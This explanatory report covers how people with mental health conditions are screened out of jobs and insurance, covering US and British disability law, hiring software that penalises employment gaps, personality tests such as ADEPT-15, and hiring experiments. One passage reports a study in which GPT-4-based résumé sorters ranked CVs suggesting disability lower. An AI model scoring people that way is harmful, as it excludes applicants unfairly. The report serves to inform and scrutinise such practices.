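# Mental-health-based exclusion in insurance and employment, and the legal protections against it

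## Mental health conditions, screening and discrimination: the basic ideas

Mental-health-based exclusion means turning people away from jobs or insurance, or offering them worse terms, because they have a mental health condition or a record of one. Such conditions include depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The exclusion happens at a screen, which is any step that scores, sorts or rejects applicants, such as a recruiter reading CVs, an insurer's health questionnaire or a program that ranks applications before anyone reads them. In the United States, the main protection for job applicants is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. In Great Britain, it is the Equality Act 2010, which also covers services such as insurance. Both laws give insurers more freedom than employers.

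Ruth is an invented applicant with an ordinary history. A doctor treated her for depression, and she was out of work for ten months. She still has a prescription for an antidepressant, but she feels well and can do the work she is looking for. She applies for a customer-service job and, because she is buying a home, for life insurance that would pay off the mortgage if she died.

Her CV doesn't mention depression, but it shows the ten-month gap. The gap is a proxy, meaning data that stands in for a condition without naming it, and so is the prescription. Proxies are often wrong; many people with a ten-month gap, for example, were looking after a parent.

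### How an applicant loses out

The employer can reject Ruth outright, but a low ranking can have the same effect without anyone deciding against her. Suppose 400 people apply, a program ranks them, and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications. If the program ranks Ruth 212th, she won't get the job and will have no decision to point to.

The insurer has more choices. It first assesses Ruth's risk, which is called underwriting, and then decides whether to cover her and on what terms. It may refuse, and she could lose the house if the lender insists on a policy. It may accept her with a loading, an extra premium for applicants it rates as higher risks. A 50% loading on a premium of $20 a month adds $3,000 over a 25-year mortgage. Or it may charge the normal price but add a mental health exclusion, a term under which it does not pay claims that arise from a mental health condition. This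 outcome is the easiest to overlook, because Ruth still gets a policy and the exclusion has no effect until somebody claims. Some insurers use a blanket exclusion, which they write into a standard policy or apply to everyone who discloses a condition, without assessing the individual.

### How many people have these conditions

*Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990-2023* (Santomauro, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there were 1.17 billion cases of mental disorder worldwide in 2023. This count includes autism, attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and intellectual disability, so it is too broad for this report. The OECD's *Trends and patterns in mental ill health* estimates that about 21% of people in OECD and EU countries had a mental disorder in 2023. That figure includes alcohol and drug use disorders and counts some people twice,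 but it also misses some cases because of stigma.

The US figures are more useful for thinking about screens because they separate illness from treatment. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and addiction services, found that 20.6% of American adults had a mental illness in 2025 and 6.9% had a serious one. Some 57.3 million adults received mental health treatment that year, but only 27.8 million had a mental illness in the same year by the survey's measure. The other 29.5 million presumably include many people like Ruth, whose treatment is working. About half of the adults with a mental illness received no treatment. A screen that took treatment as a sign of current illness would therefore be wrong about roughly half the people it flagged and would miss roughly half the people who were ill. An insurer could fairly reply that it cares more about future risk than present symptoms,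 and that past treatment may be relevant to that risk.

People with these conditions are also much less likely to have a job. The UK government's *The employment of disabled people 2025* (2025) gives an employment rate of 48.4% in 2024/25 for disabled people whose main condition is a mental health one, against 61.1% where the main condition is musculoskeletal. Among people who are not disabled the rate was 82.5% in April to June 2025, though that number comes from a different survey. (A newer annual edition appeared in November 2026. According to Disability News Service's *New DWP figures fail again to provide clarity on employment disadvantage* (2026), it again failed to show how disabled people's experience of the jobs market had changed over the year.)

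The UK release also reports how many people move into work, the stage at which hiring screens operate. Between 2014 and 2024, an average of 7.6% of workless disabled people moved into work each year, compared with 28.3% of workless people who were not disabled. These figures cover all disabled people, not only those with mental health conditions, and many of those out of work were too ill to look for a job.

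Janssens, Joosen and colleagues (2023) give a higher figure in *Improving Work Participation Outcomes Among Unemployed People with Mental Health Issues/Mental Illness*, where people with mental illness are 3 to 7 times more likely to be unemployed. They cite it from earlier work as background to a Dutch study of a tool for deciding whether to tell an employer about a mental health condition. Severity probably accounts for much of the range. HRreview's *People with a mental disorder seven times more likely to be unemployed*, reporting on OECD research, gives six to seven times for severe disorders. For anxiety and depression, it reports only that people are twice as likely to become unemployed, and Ruth's case is closer to these.

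A gap between two groups looks larger as a ratio of unemployment rates than as a difference in employment. If 4% of one group is unemployed and 12% of another, the second group's unemployment is three times as high, but its share in work is less than a tenth lower. An older OECD comparison found that the fifth of respondents with the worst mental health scores in each country had an employment rate 20% lower, on average, than everyone else.

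The employment gap alone cannot show how much discrimination there is, because some people are too unwell to work. Across health conditions, the UK release reports a strong negative correlation (-0.7) between the share of people whose condition limits them "a lot" and the share in work. But Janssens and colleagues cite a finding that 64% of Dutch managers were reluctant to hire applicants with mental health problems. Managers who report reluctance in a survey may not reject applicants in practice, so researchers run hiring experiments.

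### When a mental health condition counts as a disability

Ruth may not think of herself as disabled. Her legal protection mostly depends on whether the law does.

American courts once read the ADA's definition of disability narrowly, and Congress found that people with major depression and bipolar disorder were losing their cases before anyone examined what the employer had done. Congress widened the definition in 2008, with effect from 1 January 2009. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA against private employers, issued matching rules in 2011 and explains them in *Questions and Answers on the Final Rule Implementing the ADA Amendments Act*. The fullest official account of the definition used in Great Britain is the guidance from the Office for Disability Issues (2011), which is not itself law but which tribunals must take into account where relevant.

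| | United States (ADA, since 2009) | Great Britain (Equality Act 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | An impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as sleeping, concentrating or working | An impairment with a substantial, long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities |
| Minimum duration | None for a current or past disability | 12 months, or likely to last 12 months |
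| Benefits of treatment | Ignored | Ignored |
| Episodic condition | Counts if it is substantially limiting when active | Counts as continuing if the substantial effect is likely to recur |
| Past condition | Counts if it was once substantially limiting | Counts if it once met the whole test, including the 12 months |
| Mistaken belief that someone has a condition | Protection unless the supposed impairment is both minor and expected to last six months or less | Protection from direct discrimination and harassment if the belief is that the person is disabled |

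In British law, "substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. The obstacle for people with depression is the 12-month requirement. The Office for Disability Issues gives the example of a woman who has six weeks of depression after losing her job and, eight months later, another eight weeks after a bereavement. Because the effects have not lasted a year, the Act would cover her only if there were evidence of an underlying depression likely to recur. "Likely" here means that it could well happen. The Act does cover a man with bipolar disorder who has one episode at the start of a 13-month period and another at the end. It also covers a man whose anxiety disorder lasts eight months and then develops into five months of depression, because related conditions are counted together.

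In the United States the same woman would have a better chance. The EEOC lists major depressive disorder among the conditions that should easily qualify, along with bipolar disorder, PTSD, obsessive compulsive disorder and schizophrenia, and an episode shorter than six months can be enough. Each case still needs an individual assessment, but it should be short.

Ruth very probably has a disability under US law if her diagnosis was major depression, and may well have one if it was something milder. Her case is harder to make in Britain, because ten months out of work does not establish the required twelve months of illness. But a tribunal has to ask how she would be without the antidepressant, and if stopping it could well bring the depression back, the effects count as continuing for as long as she takes it. An employer might answer that she had a single episode and the treatment cured it,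 and the outcome would then depend on medical evidence.

The law can also protect people whose condition is in the past. The British guidance describes a woman whose mental illness met the definition of disability four years ago and has not returned. An employer who discriminates against her because of that illness still breaks the law. The ADA similarly protects people with a "record of" a disability, including those once misdiagnosed with one.

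The broadest way to qualify for protection under American disability law is to be "regarded as" disabled by an employer. This applies when an employer takes a prohibited action, such as refusing to hire someone, because of a real or imagined impairment. Ruth could qualify even if the employer did not believe that her depression limited her in any way. An employer who turns someone down over bipolar disorder cannot defend the decision by claiming to have thought the condition minor and temporary, because objectively it is neither. However, a person who qualifies only by being "regarded as" disabled has no right to reasonable accommodation.

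Both systems exclude some people. Addiction to alcohol or non-prescribed drugs is not an impairment under the British Act, though a depression that results from it can be. The ADA does not protect current illegal drug use. An applicant who meets the definition of disability still has to show that she was qualified and that the employer discriminated.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and reasonable accommodation

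Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Britain and the EU, is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It occurs, for example, if a recruiter learns that Ruth had depression and drops her application for fear that she won't cope with angry customers. In the US, the EEOC's *Depression, PTSD, & Other Mental Health Conditions in the Workplace* says that an employer may not rely on myths or stereotypes. Before rejecting someone over a condition, the employer needs objective evidence that, even with accommodation, the person cannot do the job or would pose a significant safety risk.

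Disparate impact does not require an intent to discriminate. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot adequately justify the rule. Indirect discrimination is the close equivalent in British and EU law. Suppose an employer hiring customer service staff uses software that rejects every application with a gap in employment of more than six months. If people with mental health conditions have such gaps more often than others, the software rejects them at a higher rate, and the employer has to explain why an unbroken work history matters for answering customers' questions. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, which is informal and non-binding guidance, describes a subtler version. Some programs look for applicants who resemble an employer's current successful staff.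 If past hiring excluded disabled people, the software has few examples of disabled people succeeding and may continue to exclude them, even though nobody intends it.

Reasonable accommodation, called reasonable adjustment in Britain, is a change to a test, process or job that gives a disabled person an equal chance. Ruth might have to take a timed online assessment in a noisy test centre. If her condition makes it hard to concentrate there, she could ask for a quiet room. A US employer must agree unless the change would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. But to ask, she has to reveal that she has a medical condition, and she may not know what the test measures or that she can ask. The Department of Justice therefore suggests that employers tell applicants what technology they use and how it will evaluate them, and make sure that a request does not count against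 the applicant.

### Why employers and insurers start from different rules

In the United States, an employer generally may not ask about an applicant's mental health before making a job offer. The EEOC lists narrow exceptions for when an applicant requests an accommodation and for voluntary questions used for affirmative action. After the offer, the employer may ask if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. In Great Britain, the Equality Act also restricts health questions before an offer, and Janssens and colleagues note that Dutch employers may not ask about an employee's illness.

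Discrimination is easier to prove after a job offer. An employer that offers Ruth the job, learns of her depression and then withdraws the offer will have to explain why. A rejection before any offer could have almost any reason, and the EEOC warns that discrimination at that stage is very hard to prove. It adds that many people therefore wait for an offer before they ask for an accommodation.

A life insurer, by contrast, can usually put the question on the application form and set its price by the answer. The ADA leaves insurers room to classify risks in line with state law, and the Equality Act has its own exception for decisions that rest on relevant and reliable risk information. (Health cover is a different matter in the United States, where the Affordable Care Act has since 2014 barred most plans from refusing people or charging them more over an existing condition.)

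The reasoning behind the difference is roughly that an employer pays for work and can test directly whether Ruth can do it, for example by seeing how she copes with a difficult customer, so her diagnosis adds little. An insurer promises to pay if she dies during the term, and the cost of that promise depends on how likely she is to die, which nobody can observe.

Suppose 1,000 people each want $100,000 of life cover for a year, and 900 of them have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying while the other 100 have a 2 in 1,000 chance. The insurer should expect 1.1 deaths, or $110,000 in claims, so it must charge at least $110 if everyone pays the same price. A rival that asks about health can offer the 900 a price of $100 and draw them away. The first insurer keeps the 100 riskier customers, whose expected claims average $200 each, and $110 no longer covers them. Economists call this adverse selection,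 and insurers give it as a main reason for asking about health.

The argument is sound if the insurer knows the odds. It supports charging Ruth double only if people with her history who have been treated and have recovered die at twice the usual rate. It doesn't support a blanket exclusion, which involves no estimate of her risk.

The rule for employers also has a gap. It governs what they may ask, but Ruth's employer can see the ten months on her CV without asking.

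## How hiring software picks up signs of a mental health condition

At a large employer, Ruth's CV goes first to an applicant tracking system, the software that collects applications, runs tests and sorts the results. Rieke, Janardan and colleagues (2021), in *Essential Work*, studied these systems from the applicant's side. Between early 2020 and March 2021 they applied for entry-level jobs at 15 very large American employers of hourly workers, including Walmart, Kroger and Starbucks, and recorded every step. They met screening questions and personality tests, and some test items had no apparent connection to the job. They could not see how the employers scored their answers. Each employer also sets up its system differently, so the name of the product says little about how a company sorts people. (One supplier, Workday, faces a class action from a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley.)

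### Gaps and short jobs

Résumé-matching software scores how well a CV matches the job advert. A mental health condition shows up mainly in the CV's dates, as a gap like Ruth's or as two short jobs that someone left during bad spells. Detroit Disability Power, a campaign group in Michigan, warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hiring Technology and Disability Discrimination* (2024) that screening software may mark an applicant down for a gap even when a disability caused it.

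In an invented example, the software for Ruth's customer-service job scores applicants out of 100 and forwards everyone who reaches 75. It gives 6 points for each year of customer-service experience, up to 30, and 5 points for each of eight skills in the advert that also appear on the CV. The other 30 points are for continuous work, with 2 deducted for each month out of work in the past three years. Ruth has four years of experience and seven of the eight skills. Sam, another invented applicant, has two years of experience, the same seven skills and no gap in work.

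| | Points available | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Skills | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Continuous work | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 69 | 77 |

Sam passes and Ruth doesn't, although she has twice his experience. The rule doesn't mention health, but it takes 20 points from Ruth for her ten months out of work, which is more than an applicant would earn for three years of experience. With a gap of seven months, she would have scored 75 and passed. If the employer dropped the points for continuous work and set the cut-off at 45 out of 70, both would pass and Ruth would rank first, with 59 points to Sam's 47.

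An employer could check whether people with recent employment gaps leave sooner, but even if they do, using gaps as a proxy could still be a bad idea. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* reports that Xerox found customer-service staff with short commutes stayed longer, but stopped asking applicants about their commute because the question could disadvantage people from minority neighbourhoods.

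### Language models that read the whole CV

Anyone with access to the rule that scored Ruth could find the penalty and remove it. This is much harder when an employer uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to rate or rank CVs. Suppose Ruth's CV mentions that she volunteers for a depression charity. A program that counts matching skills would ignore the charity's name. A language model processes the whole text, and any associations between depression and unreliability in its training data can affect the rating.

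*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) tested résumé sorters built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rankings were biased against CVs that listed awards or activities suggesting a disability, according to *Screened Out* (2024), a report by Luria, Scherer and colleagues for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. An applicant may therefore be sensible to leave a volunteer role that suggests a mental health condition off her CV, even though she loses the credit for it.

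### Personality questionnaires

Most modern personality tests for job applicants use the five-factor model, which describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry, feel low and react strongly to stress. In *Pre-Employment Personality Tests, Algorithmic Bias, and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, the law professor Kelly Cahill Timmons cites psychological studies that link the five factors to various mental disabilities, and concludes that the tests probably disadvantage people with those disabilities.

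According to the ABA Journal, employers have used tests that ask applicants whether they agree with statements such as "I sometimes get confused by my own thoughts and feelings" and "I am always happy". An applicant with depression who answers honestly will probably agree with the first and disagree with the second. Both answers suggest emotional instability and lower the score if the employer prefers calm, cheerful applicants. Few people without depression are always happy either, so the second item may partly measure who is willing to give the expected answer. *Advocates Say Workplace AI Vendors 'Ignore' Disability Bias* (Cullen, 2024) reports that the EEOC has said questions designed to gauge optimism could screen out workers with depression.

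Ruth, who feels well, might score like anyone else. A questionnaire measures how she sees herself on the day, so it is more likely to pick up her condition if she applies while still recovering or answers with last year in mind. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, argues more generally that personality traits are poor predictors of productivity but may strongly indicate mental illness. If that is right, an employer that uses such a test learns more about applicants' health than about their work.

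The best-known case is that of Kyle Behm, an American college student who took time off to get treatment for bipolar disorder. In 2012 he applied online for hourly jobs, and seven companies rejected him. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's account, in which Behm discovered that the problem was his answers to a personality test that graded him on traits including agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism.

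His father Roland, a lawyer, filed discrimination charges with the EEOC. The agency added the charges against two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an existing investigation into whether personality tests discriminate against people with conditions such as depression or bipolar disorder. Kroger declined to comment, and PetSmart said it was committed to fair recruitment. The result of the investigation does not seem to be public. The EEOC must keep charges confidential unless a case goes to court.

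A low test score can be enough to keep an applicant from getting a job, even if the employer says it is only one factor among many. In a separate case reported by Good Morning America, Kroger said in court documents that it turned down a hearing- and speech-impaired applicant partly because of a 40% score on its assessment.

### The complaints against Aon

Aon, a consulting firm that says it runs more than 30 million assessments a year, sells a personality test called ADEPT-15. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, describes the test in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). Applicants see two statements at a time, choose the one they agree with more and mark how strongly. They can't reject both or skip the pair. The software uses their earlier answers to choose the next pair from more than 1,000 statements. Aon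 generally pairs statements that sound about equally desirable, so that applicants can't simply pick the more flattering one.

This design makes faking harder, but it also leaves an unwell applicant without a good answer. For example, she might have to choose between two statements such as "I worry about making mistakes" and "Some days I find it hard to get started" (an invented pair). If she has anxiety and depression, she may agree strongly with both, and whichever she chooses will count against her on some trait.

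Two of the 15 traits that ADEPT-15 can score are "Positivity", which covers how happy, optimistic and resilient someone is, and "Composure", which covers how calm and relaxed they are. The ACLU argues that low scores on these traits overlap with depression and anxiety. Its evidence is more detailed for autism, where it compares statements from the test with two clinical questionnaires and finds close matches. For depression and anxiety, it relies on the definitions of the traits and on research in which people with disabilities tend to score at the extremes. This evidence makes lower scores likely, but it doesn't measure how applicants with depression score on ADEPT-15.

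In late 2023 the ACLU filed charges with the EEOC against Aon and an unnamed mid-sized employer, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant with mental health disabilities and others in the same position. He remembered test statements such as "I have difficulty controlling my emotions". At the end of May 2024, the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, to investigate Aon's claims that its tests are "bias-free".

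In marketing quoted by the ACLU, Aon says that its assessments have no adverse impact and that it designed ADEPT-15 from the start to keep differences by disability status minimal. It also describes a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. Cullen reported in June 2024 that the EEOC and the FTC were investigating. Neither seems to have announced a result since.

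### Timed games

Employers also use short games that test memory, attention or arithmetic. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024) describes one that Aon sells. Applicants memorise the position and order of highlighted shapes while doing distracting tasks, such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical, and receive a score from 0 to 100. Aon recommends using the game before anyone reads CVs, and says employers often set a cut-off score for ability tests of this kind.

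A mental health condition can lower the score in such a game even though none of the questions concern mood. Poor concentration is a symptom of depression, time pressure can worsen anxiety, and some psychiatric medicines make people drowsy. Aon has published average gridChallenge scores by race, which were highest for white test-takers, but the ACLU found no comparable analysis for disability.

The Center for Democracy and Technology studied what such tests are like for disabled people. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Luria and colleagues asked 17 disabled people to try up to eight simulated assessments and then interviewed them for an hour. Eleven had or were looking for hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. The assessments included a personality test, a test of workplace judgement, an AI-scored video interview and several games, including one in which players inflate balloons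 and try to collect them before they burst.

Nine of the 17 participants could not complete at least one assessment because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The group did worst on a game in which players pop bubbles containing sums that match a target number. Seven people couldn't finish it, nine scored below the fifth percentile, and one did better. Most participants thought the tests measured their abilities poorly. A lawyer with a brain injury who scored in the fourth percentile on one game pointed out that they take depositions and argue motions in court.

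The study is small and does not measure what happens to people like Ruth. Its 17 participants reported disabilities including cognitive, visual and hearing disabilities, autism and brain injury, but none reported a mental health condition. The study had no comparison group of people without disabilities. The researchers used test-preparation websites and could not confirm that employers use identical versions of the tests. A peer-reviewed version, *Disqualified by Disability*, followed in 2026 with the same participants.

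Two of the findings still matter to applicants with anxiety or depression. One website's only adjustment was 25% more time, and the other offered none, so applicants who needed anything else would have had to find someone to ask. Several participants said they would have dropped out of a real application at this stage, and an employer that looks only at the scores of people who finish would miss them.

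### Recorded video interviews

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions alone on camera, and software may score the recording based on their face, voice or words.

The objection to scoring job candidates' faces and voices is that they also carry information about health. *Characterizing Hirability via Personality and Behavior* (2020) notes that researchers use audio and visual cues to estimate depression and stress as well as personality traits. A depressed person may speak slowly, in a flat voice, and smile little. A model that rewards energy and warmth will give her a lower score for these symptoms without ever classifying her as depressed.

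HireVue, a large supplier of video interviews, once said that 29% of an applicant's score came from facial movements, according to *Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral* (2020). In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US research and campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate, partly out of concern for people with depression. HireVue later ended its facial analysis, according to a 2021 article by Roy Maurer cited in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023).

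Facial scoring remained on the market, at least in practice tests. The system that Luria and colleagues used assigned an emotional label to each of nine answers. Of the fourteen people who completed the test, it labelled only one "happy", in two of the nine answers. Overall, it labelled 40% of expressions neutral and 18% angry. Without figures for people who aren't disabled, it is unclear whether these results reflect disability or just how people look when they talk to a webcam.

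Aon, by contrast, says that technology for scoring visual cues is not advanced enough, so its video product, vidAssess-AI, converts speech to text and scores the wording. According to the ACLU, the software links particular words and phrases to the traits in ADEPT-15. Applicants don't lose points for not smiling, but one who describes a hard year at work in gloomy terms could still lose points for "Positivity". Because the interview scores the same traits as the questionnaire, it also inherits any fault in the questionnaire.

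These product details date from 2024 or earlier, and a supplier can change its scoring at any time, so an employer or regulator judging a tool needs the documents for the version in use. Applicants will struggle to get them. The ACLU says that Aon's technical manual for ADEPT-15 was publicly available until Aon disabled the link at some point after the EEOC charges.

### Social media and background checks

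Some suppliers estimate personality from a CV or social media profile, without testing the applicant. Detroit Disability Power names Humantic AI and Crystal among the products to watch for, and warns that AI tools can treat language about disability as less "positive". If Ruth had posted publicly about her depression, a tool like this could lower her score because of the post.

Background checks, drug tests and application questions can also pick up signs of a mental health condition. Six of the 15 applications that Rieke and colleagues completed required consent to a background check, and most required consent to a drug test. Some drug tests detect sedatives prescribed for anxiety and stimulants prescribed for ADHD. Application forms also commonly ask about disability status and public benefits. Employers have lawful reasons to collect these answers, such as monitoring and tax credits, but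 applicants have to trust that the answers aren't used in scoring. There is less evidence that these data change who gets hired than there is for the other inputs, so I would treat them as a risk to check, not a known cause of rejection.

### How a model trained on current staff repeats old rejections

Suppliers often defend a test by saying it compares each applicant with the employer's current top performers. Timmons shares the Department of Justice's worry about this method and thinks it is especially dangerous for people with mental disabilities. How much harm it does depends on which group the developer compares the top performers with, a technical choice that employers rarely hear about.

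Suppose a company's recruiters have for years passed over people with long employment gaps. Only 20 of its 1,000 staff (2%) had a gap of more than six months before they joined, compared with 15% of its applicants. Managers rate 200 of the staff as top performers, including four of the 20 with gaps. That is one in five, the same as for everyone else, so a past gap has made no difference to how well people do the job.

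The developer now builds a model to find applicants who resemble the 200 top performers by comparing those performers with the general pool of applicants. Only 2% of the top performers had a gap, against 15% of the pool, so the model gives gaps a large negative weight. The next applicant like Ruth gets a low score because earlier recruiters turned away similar people.

If the developer had compared the top performers with the other 800 staff, the software would have given gaps no weight, because they were equally common in both groups. But this method is also unreliable, because only 20 people had gaps. Even if gaps made no difference, two or fewer of those 20 would be among the top performers about one time in five, just by chance. A gap would then appear to at least halve someone's chances of doing well.

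Deleting an employment gap from the data may not fully remove its influence, because the model can still use details that may accompany the gap, such as short jobs, an older last reference and a low "Positivity" score. The ratings may also be unfair if managers marked people down for taking sick leave.

Ordinary use of the model doesn't correct the mistake, because employers see only how the people they hired turned out. O'Neil contrasts hiring with professional sport, where teams constantly check their predictions against results. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* relays her point that if Kyle Behm became a star employee somewhere else, the companies that rejected him would be unlikely to find out.

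### The case for testing

Without a test, a person usually screens the applicants, and people can be prejudiced too. The Dutch managers who admitted they were reluctant to hire people with mental health problems also read CVs and hold interviews. A test puts applicants through the same process and scores them the same way. Ruth's depression can affect her score only through a proxy. Tests also save employers time, which matters when hundreds of people apply. Aon's marketing describes a client that used an assessment to screen out 62% of applicants.

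Test scores can also be checked, unlike an interviewer's hunch. An employer can keep the scores, wait a year and see whether high scorers did better work, which specialists call validating the test. Some of the disabled people in the Luria study also liked being able to take a test at home and prepare an answer before recording it.

I find this persuasive as an argument for structured testing in general, but much less so as a defence of personality tests. Timmons calls the evidence on how well they predict job performance mixed. Cognitive tests have a longer record, but Luria and colleagues cite research showing that experts substantially overestimated the tests' accuracy for decades. Even a validated test can exclude people unfairly, because it may predict performance well on average but badly for applicants with depression, and the average won't reveal that.

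Aon's figure on pass rates is the right kind of evidence, but it relies on candidates reporting a disability, so the many who don't disclose depression count as non-disabled. It also apparently combines all disabilities, so good results for wheelchair users could hide poor ones for people with anxiety.

Other suppliers say they can't measure the effect because the ADA forbids employers from asking applicants whether they have a disability. Timmons replies that the ban doesn't stop suppliers from doing the research outside hiring. A supplier could pay volunteers who aren't applying for a job to take the test, ask them about their mental health, and compare the scores.

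## What experiments show about hiring when a mental health condition is known

Ruth can't tell from a rejection whether her depression had anything to do with it, because the employer may have had a stronger candidate. Researchers test for this with correspondence studies. They invent two applicants with matching schooling, experience and skills, give one a history of depression, and send both applications to the same real vacancy. They repeat this with several hundred employers, swapping which application mentions the depression so that layout and wording can't explain the result. Then they count callbacks, meaning invitations to interview or, in some studies, any sign of interest. If the applicants with a history of depression get fewer callbacks, employers are reacting to that history.

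Employers don't know they are in an experiment, so they have no reason to give a flattering answer, as a manager filling in a survey might. But the experiment can't follow hiring past the callback, because an invented applicant can't attend an interview.

*Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025) reviews 69 hiring experiments on disability and traces the first one with real employers to 1973. In that experiment, a young man asked for work in person at factories in Connecticut and got 32 interviews. At 16 of them he said he had spent the past nine months travelling, and at the other 16 he said he had spent them in a mental hospital. He received four job offers as a traveller and two as a former patient. That gap is consistent with discrimination but could easily be chance, since six offers would split at least that unevenly about two times in three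 even if his story had made no difference. Most later researchers have used written applications and much larger samples.

### Applications to real vacancies

In *The stigma of mental illness in the labor market*, Hipes, Lucas and colleagues (2016) report an American experiment with a sample of 635. They applied for software jobs on Craigslist, a classified advertising site, as a fictional man with an honours degree from a prestigious computer science programme and a good record as a software engineer. They told some employers that he had been out of work for six months because of a mental illness, and others that the reason was a physical injury.

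Belgian economists ran two experiments. For *First Depressed, Then Discriminated Against?* (2014), Baert, De Visschere and colleagues sent pairs of applications to 304 vacancies, including jobs for laboratory workers, production workers and barkeepers. Both applicants were 37 or 38 and had been unemployed for a year. One attributed this to a severe depression from which he or she had completely recovered, while the other gave no reason. For *First depressed, then discriminated against?* (2016), Baert, De Visschere and colleagues added a third applicant who had only just become unemployed, and sent 288 sets of three applications between May and July 2015.

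The largest sample comes from Norway, where Bjørnshagen (2021), for *The mark of mental health problems*, sent 1,398 applications in pairs to 699 employers between September 2019 and December 2020. The applicants were young, and one in each pair gave mental health problems as the reason for a past break in employment. The pandemic began partway through, but it doesn't seem to explain the results. The table also includes a 2003 experiment in Hong Kong that Schwitter and colleagues describe.

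| Experiment | What the applicant disclosed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2003 | Former depression | Applicant with no disability | 13% called back, against 36% |
| Belgium, 2013–14, Baert and colleagues | A year out of work after severe depression | A year out of work, no reason given | 13% invited to interview in both groups |
| Belgium, 2015, Baert and colleagues | A year out of work after depression | Newly unemployed applicant | 34% less likely to get an interview |
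| Same experiment | Same | A year out of work, no reason given | No significant difference |
| United States, published 2016, Hipes and colleagues | Six months out of work after mental illness | Six months out of work after physical injury | About 15% called back, against about 22% |
| Norway, 2019–20, Bjørnshagen | Mental health problems as the reason for a past break | Equally qualified applicant | 27% less likely to get an interview, 22% less likely to get any positive reply |

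At the Norwegian rate of 27% fewer interviews, an applicant with a known mental health condition would have to send about 137 applications to get as many interviews as an equally qualified rival gets from 100. The American figures imply about 147 applications for the same number of callbacks. An applicant could miss a gap of this size because no single rejection would look odd.

How much an applicant seems to lose depends on whom the researchers compare her with. In the 2015 Belgian experiment, applicants who disclosed a year of depression did much worse than those who had recently lost a job, but about as badly as those who left a year unexplained, so much of the penalty may come from the gap itself. The American applicants all had the same gap, and those who attributed it to an injury did better than those who attributed it to a mental illness. Together, the results suggest that recruiters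 more readily forgive a gap with a physical cause, and that they treat applicants who disclose depression about the same as those who give no explanation. The comparison is loose, since it sets Belgian barkeepers beside American software engineers. Still, silence about her illness would not necessarily protect Ruth, because the Belgian recruiters treated an unexplained year much as the scoring rule in the previous section treated her ten months.

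In the first Belgian experiment, each applicant got 40 interview invitations from 304 vacancies, a rate of 13%. The experiment was too small to show that employers were fair, because the true disadvantage could have been as much as 3.6 percentage points. That is more than a quarter of the interview rate and about the size of the Norwegian effect.

The average also concealed a difference between male and female recruiters. Where the contact person for the job was a man, applicants who gave no reason got 20 interviews and those who mentioned depression got 12. Where it was a woman, the figures were 20 and 28. Baert and colleagues conclude that female recruiters rewarded the disclosure, perhaps for its honesty or out of sympathy, though the experiment didn't test motives. Both differences were significant in their statistical test, but each depends on only 16 vacancies where the employer invited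 one applicant and not the other, and 16 coin tosses split 12 to 4 or wider about 8% of the time. The team also couldn't assign recruiters at random, as it could applicants. In the 2015 experiment the penalties were among male applicants, whereas in the first experiment men who mentioned depression had done slightly better than men who didn't. I would not base advice on either pattern.

A 2023 meta-analysis of correspondence studies found that applicants with a mental disability received around 40% fewer positive callbacks, about the same as applicants with a physical disability. Schwitter and colleagues add that the pooled studies covered such different conditions that the average is hard to interpret. Evidence on mental health is also limited. Of the 28 separate experiments with real or simulated screening decisions that they reviewed, half concerned wheelchair users. The few on mental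 health tested depression, an unspecified mental illness or, in a small study from 1976, bipolar disorder. None tested schizophrenia, PTSD or anxiety. Their search ran to January 2025 and found no experiment on mental health with human employers newer than the Norwegian one, although it could have missed studies that don't use terms such as "disability" or "illness".

### Why employers call back less often

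One explanation is that employers expect awkward encounters. *Job applicants with a history of mental illness suffer* (Hipes, 2016) describes how the American team tested this by applying for both on-site jobs and jobs done mostly from home. The team predicted that employers would mind a mental illness less in someone they would rarely meet, but the location of the job made no difference. The 2015 Belgian experiment compared jobs with more and less customer contact and also found no significant difference.

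Employers may instead expect more sick leave or weaker work. Economists call this statistical discrimination, where an employer uses a person's group to guess at something it can't see about the individual. If this is the reason, better evidence about the individual should shrink the gap. A 2024 British experiment on wheelchair users tested this by giving some applicants a good reference and stronger skills, and the gap widened. Recruiters may reason differently about depression, which they might expect to recur. But the applicant in the American experiment had an excellent record, and it didn't close the gap with the man who had been injured.

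These experiments measure whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently. They don't show whether employers' expectations of those applicants are wrong, because the applicants are invented and nobody can observe how they would have performed. The law decides whether an employer's reason for treating them differently is good enough.

### Studies that ask people to rate applicants

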